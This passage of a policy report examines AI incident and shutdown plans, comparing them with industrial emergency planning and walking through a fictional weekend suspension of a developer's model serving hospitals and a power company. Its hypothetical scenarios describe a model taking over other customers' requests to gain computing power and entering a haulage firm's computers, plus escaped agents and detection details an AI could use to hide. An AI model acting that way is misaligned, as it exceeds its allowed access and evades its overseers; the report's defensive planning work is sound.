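Unlike the chlorine at the Kelderby works, a model's weights can be copied, and some developers publish them for anyone to download and run. After that, the developer can't switch the model off, return it to an earlier version or see what people do with it. Wasil and colleagues point out that weights cannot be "unreleased", and in their hypothetical biological case someone finds a cheap way round the safeguards within months of publication.

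Most of an on-site plan is useless for a model whose weights have been published, because there is no site. The developer could still warn the public, stop distributing the weights and ask cloud companies not to run the model. Wasil and colleagues would focus mostly on the decision to publish, for example by requiring the developer of a dangerous model to show beforehand that the risk is acceptable. A plan written after publication can only help other people defend themselves.

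That makes publishing the plan easier to defend for a downloadable model than for one that only its developer runs. Anyone with the weights can already study and alter the safeguards, so there is less to gain by keeping the plan secret, and the people who need the warning could be anywhere. Downloadable models also protect their users from losing access. A hospital that ran its own copy would still have had the model on 12 June, although it would have had to fix any faults in the model on its own.

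The problem arises with privately licensed models as well as free downloads. In the case that Colgan and colleagues imagine, the developer kept no control over the adapted version made by a private licensee. Anyone assessing a developer's shutdown plan should therefore ask what share of the running copies it covers.

### Where the comparison holds

| | Misuse | Loss of control | Service suspension |
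|---|---|---|---|
| Can planners identify who is in danger? | Sometimes, from the likely target | Not for the escape itself; yes for people a shutdown would cut off | Mostly, from lists of customers and suppliers |
| Can those people use advance knowledge? | Security and health staff can; households hardly | Governments and utilities can; households hardly | Yes, by preparing a fallback |
| Would publication weaken the plan? | Yes, if it described the monitoring | Possibly, for the same reason | Hardly at all |
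| Can an outside authority act? | Yes, through existing police, health and cyber agencies | Only if a company with control of the system obeys | Yes, but often by causing the suspension |

Service suspension fits the industrial model best, although it is the least frightening of the three. Developers could publish that part of their plans almost in full, and hospitals and other essential services could use it to prepare and rehearse their own fallbacks. A developer could also run a drill, giving these services a week's warning and then switching off their access for an hour so they could see what stopped working.

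In cases of misuse, an AI developer may be the first to notice that someone is planning an attack. The people who most need to hear about it are those who can patch the software or guard the laboratory, who are comparable to the fire crew and the neighbouring warehouse in an industrial accident. They need a telephone number and a plan agreed with the developer, neither of which has to be public.

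The industrial model fits loss of control worst. Its on-site half carries over, including a named person who can stop the AI system at night and exercises that test whether that person can, but the leaflet and the map mostly don't. The public would benefit from knowing who would act if the developer could not, but American officials don't yet have an answer for most of the steps after the third.

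## How an AI contingency plan could be divided among readers

A developer could give each reader only the part of its AI contingency plan that the reader needs. For example, a hospital that relies on an AI model needs to know what will happen to its service if the developer switches the model off, but not how the developer would detect an escaped agent. Since 2023, researchers have made several proposals for what such a plan should contain, but they have written more about how developers and governments should respond than about who should read it.

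### Proposals from 2023 to 2026

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes what a developer could do if it discovered that a model it had released was dangerous. The developer could block particular users, limit how often people use the model, remove some of its abilities, forbid risky uses or shut it down. It could also combine these measures, for example by cutting off everyone except an approved list of essential customers.

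O'Brien and colleagues wanted each developer to have a written response plan listing the events that would start it, the members of the response team and who could make which decisions. They offered Toyota's production line, which any worker could stop by pulling a cord, as one model for sharing the power to shut down an AI system.

The developer and any customers whose work affects people's safety would agree in advance on a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. The contract would require the fallback to be ready. It might also exempt safety suspensions from any guarantee of reliable service, so that the developer would not feel pressure to restart a dangerous model. If the developer suspended a model, it would contact these customers first.

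The framework is now three years old, and parts of it have become familiar. By 2025 the Future of Life Institute was asking companies whether they had tested a rollback and held a live drill. O'Brien and colleagues also feared that companies would hesitate to withdraw a model once more customers depended on it, and that worry looks reasonable in hindsight. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days, before many customers depended on either. Anthropic's reluctance to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026 may be an example of the hesitation they feared.

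Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, gave the government a larger role. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured, evidence-based argument that the model does not endanger national security. Anything that later weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident, even if nobody was hurt. Under a similar rule, the Kelderby works might claim that people in every street could hear its siren. If nobody on the new housing estate heard the next test, the works would have to report an incident.

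The developer would have to report an incident to a government agency within 24 hours, through named contacts and a telephone line staffed day and night. The agency would co-ordinate any emergency containment. It could then investigate the cause and order all relevant developers to fix the same weakness.

In Ortega's example, a developer discovers that an attacker has used its model to prepare deceptive e-mails to employees of an electricity grid operator. The developer calls the agency six hours later, and the agency warns the operator. Employees could open the e-mails during those six hours, so the developer would do better to call the operator directly as soon as it discovers the attack.

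Ortega's definition of an incident also gives developers a reason to claim as little as possible, because fewer claims mean fewer incidents to report. Ortega acknowledges this and suggests that the agency could review each case before release to check that it includes the main claims.

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, suggested that developers give governments their detailed accounts of how things could go wrong, which governments could use to write response plans and design exercises. Even so, an official who had read every developer's scenarios might not know what cloud and power companies intended to do.

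In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (March 2026), Mengesha notes that developers have set out when they will tighten their own safeguards, but in a crisis, developers, cloud companies, utilities and the government might be discussing their responses together for the first time. Mengesha thinks companies will keep neglecting to prepare for a coordinated response because each would pay for its own preparations while everyone shared the benefit.

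Mengesha's paper argues that preparation is neglected but does not measure by how much, and its diagram of the gap is a sketch rather than a count of what policies contain. The paper cites experiments on climate change in which people stopped co-operating when they were unsure where a dangerous threshold lay, even if they would have preferred to co-operate. AI companies might behave the same way, but the comparison is only suggestive because there are few of them and they can talk to each other.

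To close the gap, a public authority would run a "Scenario Response Registry". The registry would hold a library of possible crises, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file plans for responding to them. Each organisation would state what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority would compare the plans to find gaps and overlaps. Anyone might be able to read the library, but only the authority and the organisations involved could read the plans. A comparison like this could have shown in 2009 that five oil companies were relying on the same spill contractor.

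Mengesha would reward good filings, perhaps with access to government contracts or publicly funded computing. Companies might also have to post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when they had promised to. A first version would need only a set of scenarios, some willing organisations, a body to review their filings, and regular tabletop exercises.

### Ten elements and four readers

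The table below is this report's own combination of these proposals and practice at industrial sites. "Critical customers" are organisations that could endanger people if they lost access to the model. The regulator is the public authority that receives the plan, and the independent evaluator tests the developer's arrangements but does not run them.

| Element | Public | Critical customers | Regulator | Independent evaluator | Reason for the division |
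|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers | Kinds of event that start the plan | Events that could interrupt their service | Exact thresholds | Exact thresholds and recent alerts | An attacker could stay just below a published threshold |
| Who decides | Post, and whether its holder can act alone | The same | Post and order of deputies | Records of past decisions | The post shows who is accountable |
| Round-the-clock contact | Number for reporting an incident | Separate priority line | Duty officers' lines, in both directions | Results of surprise calls | Strangers need a way in, but could jam a single line |
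| Power to suspend service | General grounds, and how to appeal | Contract terms and any exemption | Legal powers and how to give an order | Proof that the switch works | Customers can prepare only if they know the terms |
| Warning to dependent customers | Promised notice and who comes first | Draft message, replacement model, likely length | List of critical customers | Results of test warnings | The full list would show where an outage would hurt most |
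| Notice to affected parties | Deadline and method | The same | Draft notices and foreign contacts | Times of past discoveries and notices | Nobody can list all the possible victims beforehand |
| Drill findings | Date, scenario, number of faults, repair deadlines | Faults that affect them | All faults | Full records, and power to repeat a test | An unrepaired fault could help an attacker |
| Staff names | None | Their own contact | Duty officers and deputies | Staff to interview | An impostor could use the names |
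| Detection details | How quickly staff noticed the last surprise test | Signs to report from their own systems | Methods and known gaps, read at the developer's office | Full access there | A person or an AI system could use them to hide |
| Technical containment steps | Share of running copies the developer can stop | What they must disconnect themselves | Order of steps and outside help required | Every step | Responders need instructions, while others need to know the limits |

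The regulator reads the detection details at the developer's office because each copy kept elsewhere increases the risk of theft. The evaluator has to try to defeat the safeguards, so it sees more technical detail than the regulator. The developer should pay for the evaluation, but the regulator should choose the evaluator so that the developer can't pick a friendly one.

The hospital should receive instructions written for it, not an excerpt from the developer's plan. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, supports this approach by calling for standard AI incident playbooks for developers, for the organisations that deploy their models, and for regulators, because existing incident response models do not fit the risks of frontier AI. It also recommends exercises that test how developers and deployers work together.

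Most of the contact numbers cost very little to arrange, and developers do not need to wait for a registry. Zhang and colleagues recommend dedicated channels between developers and the authorities in China, too, so that information moves quickly in an emergency.

### A suspension over a weekend

Suppose Fennick, a fictional developer, supplies a model to twelve hospitals and a regional power company. Kelderby's hospital uses it to sort chest scans, and the power company uses it to forecast demand and schedule repair crews. At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, some customers start getting answers to questions they did not ask.

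This opening adapts a scenario by O'Brien and colleagues in which a model takes over other customers' requests to gain more computing power. In their version, an automatic limit cuts off most users when more than 3% of answers are unsatisfactory, but essential customers stay connected, and about 15% of their requests still go wrong. The night team works out what is happening by 5 a.m. and shuts the model down while the chief executive is asleep.

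A hospital that stays connected could be worse off with wrong answers than with none, so the night lead at Fennick checks the hospitals' answers first.

| Time since first alert | What happens | Who needed which part beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | An automatic limit cuts off ordinary customers; the hospitals and power company stay connected | Night lead: triggers and the list of critical customers |
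| 20 minutes | The night lead finds wrong answers at two hospitals and suspends the model for everyone | Night lead: her authority to act alone |
| 30 minutes | Fennick finishes ringing its 13 critical customers; one hospital has not answered | Customers: the priority line, so they can check that the call is genuine |
| 1 hour | A doctor at Kelderby sorts scans by hand; the power company uses Friday's forecast | Both: their fallback instructions |
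| 2 hours | The regulator's duty officer reaches the silent hospital through the health service | Regulator: the customer list and emergency contacts |
| 5 hours | Fennick finds that the model also entered a haulage firm's computers, and rings the firm with an unconfirmed warning | Haulage firm: the public number, to check the caller |
| 8 hours | Fennick announces the suspension and promises an update that evening | Reporters: the published grounds and notice periods |
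| 12 hours | Scans pile up, and Kelderby calls in a second doctor | Hospital managers: the likely length of a suspension |
| 24 hours | Fennick offers an older model; the power company accepts, but Kelderby has never tested it on scans and refuses | Both: the choice of replacement, months earlier |
| 36 hours | Kelderby's doctors need rest; the hospital that had promised to help uses the same model and has its own queue | Regulator: both hospitals' fallback plans |
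| 48 hours | The evaluator replays the incident and finds that the repaired model can still take over a request | Evaluator: detection details and containment steps |
| 60 hours | A second repair passes the test, and the power company returns to the newer model | Regulator and evaluator: the conditions for restarting |
| 72 hours | Kelderby reconnects after trying the model on scans that doctors have already sorted | Hospital: its own test for a safe return |

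Fennick cuts the hospitals off without warning because the answers are already unsafe. If the fault were a leak of customers' billing records, Fennick might give them an hour to prepare. The plan should state when the night lead can skip the warning, or she may lose time wondering whether she will be blamed.

The hospitals also could not safely base their fallback plans on a promise to keep them connected. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, a company considers leaving its model available to approved customers but withdraws it from everyone after deciding that attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

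The worst hours at Kelderby come on Sunday afternoon, although neither hospital has been obviously careless. Each has a fallback, but both depend on the same model. The regulator could have noticed this by comparing their plans, and the two managers could have noticed it if one had asked the other which model his software used. Fennick might not have known about their agreement to help each other.

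By Monday morning, Fennick will want to restart. Every hour of the suspension costs it money, and the first repair seems to work until the evaluator tests it. A contract that exempts safety suspensions would ease the pressure to restart, but it would not reduce the harm at a hospital that had promised in writing to keep a fallback and never prepared one.

Households in Kelderby needed nothing from the plan before the weekend, although patients would be better off if the hospital had read its part. The haulage firm's case best supports the public column, because the firm had no contract with Fennick and Fennick could not have put it on a contact list in advance. When a stranger rings at seven on a Saturday morning to say that an AI model has been in the firm's computers, the night manager needs a published number to call back.

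### Objections to the division

Advocates of full publication would point out that the table hides the details most in need of checking. For example, Fennick might have set its automatic limit too high, so that the hospitals received wrong answers for an hour before the first alert. An outsider could not discover this from the words "kinds of event that start the plan". The result of the last surprise test would help, because readers could see how long the staff took to notice a problem and argue about whether that was fast enough. They would still have to rely on the evaluator to find the error in the limit.

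People who want to restrict plans have a good objection to publishing even the general grounds for suspension. An attacker who learns that Fennick suspends its model when customers receive one another's answers could try to disrupt twelve hospitals by faking that fault, without breaking into any of them. Fennick can make this harder by keeping the thresholds and the customer list confidential, and tested fallbacks would reduce the harm if he succeeded. But he could probably guess the general grounds even if Fennick withheld them, and the hospitals cannot plan for an outage without knowing what might cause one.

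Supporters of separate versions for different readers would accept the principle but want more columns. The hospital and the power company need different instructions, and there is no column for the cloud company that runs the model or for a software supplier whose customers do not know which model they are using. But extra versions can become inconsistent, as Severnside's did. A common plan with a one-page sheet for each role would probably be easier to maintain.

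Sceptics who would judge plans by exercises could object that Fennick might fill in every cell without being able to do what it had written. This is the most serious of the four objections, and it is why the evaluator's column consists largely of test results. Those results mean little if Fennick chooses when the tests happen, so the evaluator should be able to ring the night desk without notice and ask for a real suspension on a test system.

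Even a good drill could miss the Sunday afternoon problem. If Fennick switched off the model for an hour, both hospitals would cope, and nobody would learn that each was relying on the other. Somebody would still have to read the two fallback plans together to find that out.

### Signs of an empty disclosure

A developer could publish its part of the table and still tell readers almost nothing. Mengesha expects that some organisations might file detailed plans they cannot or do not intend to carry out, and that others might mistake filing a plan for being prepared.

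Stock wording is the easiest problem for an outsider to spot. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' published frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development. It was often unclear who had the final decision. Companies also tended to promise to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them in advance.

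The scores are the researchers' judgements of what companies had written by 2025, not of what they did. But the same wording would be just as unhelpful in a response plan. Kelderby's hospital could hardly prove that Fennick had broken a promise to warn it "as appropriate", but it could easily check whether Fennick had kept a promise to ring within half an hour.

A reader can test a promise by trying to describe an event that would show the company had broken it. She can also replace the company's name with a competitor's and see whether the paragraph still makes sense. Identical wording is sometimes harmless, as in a standard incident-reporting form, but a description of who can stop a particular model should be specific to the company.

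Over-redaction is harder to recognise because a gap, such as missing staff names, can be legitimate. Comparing companies is more useful. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted the best practice found anywhere among the twelve would score 54%, three times the median. If one developer publishes how soon it will warn customers and another withholds this as too dangerous, the second should explain why its case is different.

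Readers should also compare successive editions. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker or less specific without a clear justification. A list of changes, with reasons, would help readers tell whether a deletion removed a commitment or only a routine detail such as a telephone number. Readers should also look for subjects that a company has left out without marking a redaction.

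A telephone number in a plan is useful only if someone answers it. An outsider can look for the date of the last unannounced test call, how long someone took to answer, and whether that person could reach the night lead. If the developer gives none of these, a reporter could ring the public number once at a weekend, but should not use the priority lines. She could say straight away that she is not reporting an emergency, then ask how incident calls reach the duty team. A general e-mail address with no promised response time is a warning sign, particularly after OpenAI's message to an Australian public mailbox.

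Finally, even if a developer does everything right, the agency it reports to might have nobody able to act. Ortega deliberately does not address whether the government would have the technical staff for the investigations he proposes. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) ask what a government would need to be able to do in many different crises, without first predicting which is most likely.

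A pilot study published in August 2026 rated 13 of 65 government capabilities, with at most two raters for each. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 had no substitute, so a single gap could make the whole response fail. For biological and cyber incidents, existing agencies seemed able to do more without special preparation. The researchers made the ratings themselves and say the results are tentative. The pilot suggests that one well-staffed hotline would not be enough, but it doesn't show how ready any particular government is.

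An outsider looking for a working receiver can start with the public sources that *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* uses, including the websites of national computer emergency teams, reports of regional exercises, and official incident notices and investigations. If she finds nothing, she can ask the agency how many people are on duty at three on a Sunday morning, whether they have taken part in a drill with a developer, and whether they can contact a hospital themselves or must wait for a manager. The exact number of staff might help an attacker, so the agency could give a minimum instead. The other answers would not help an attacker much.
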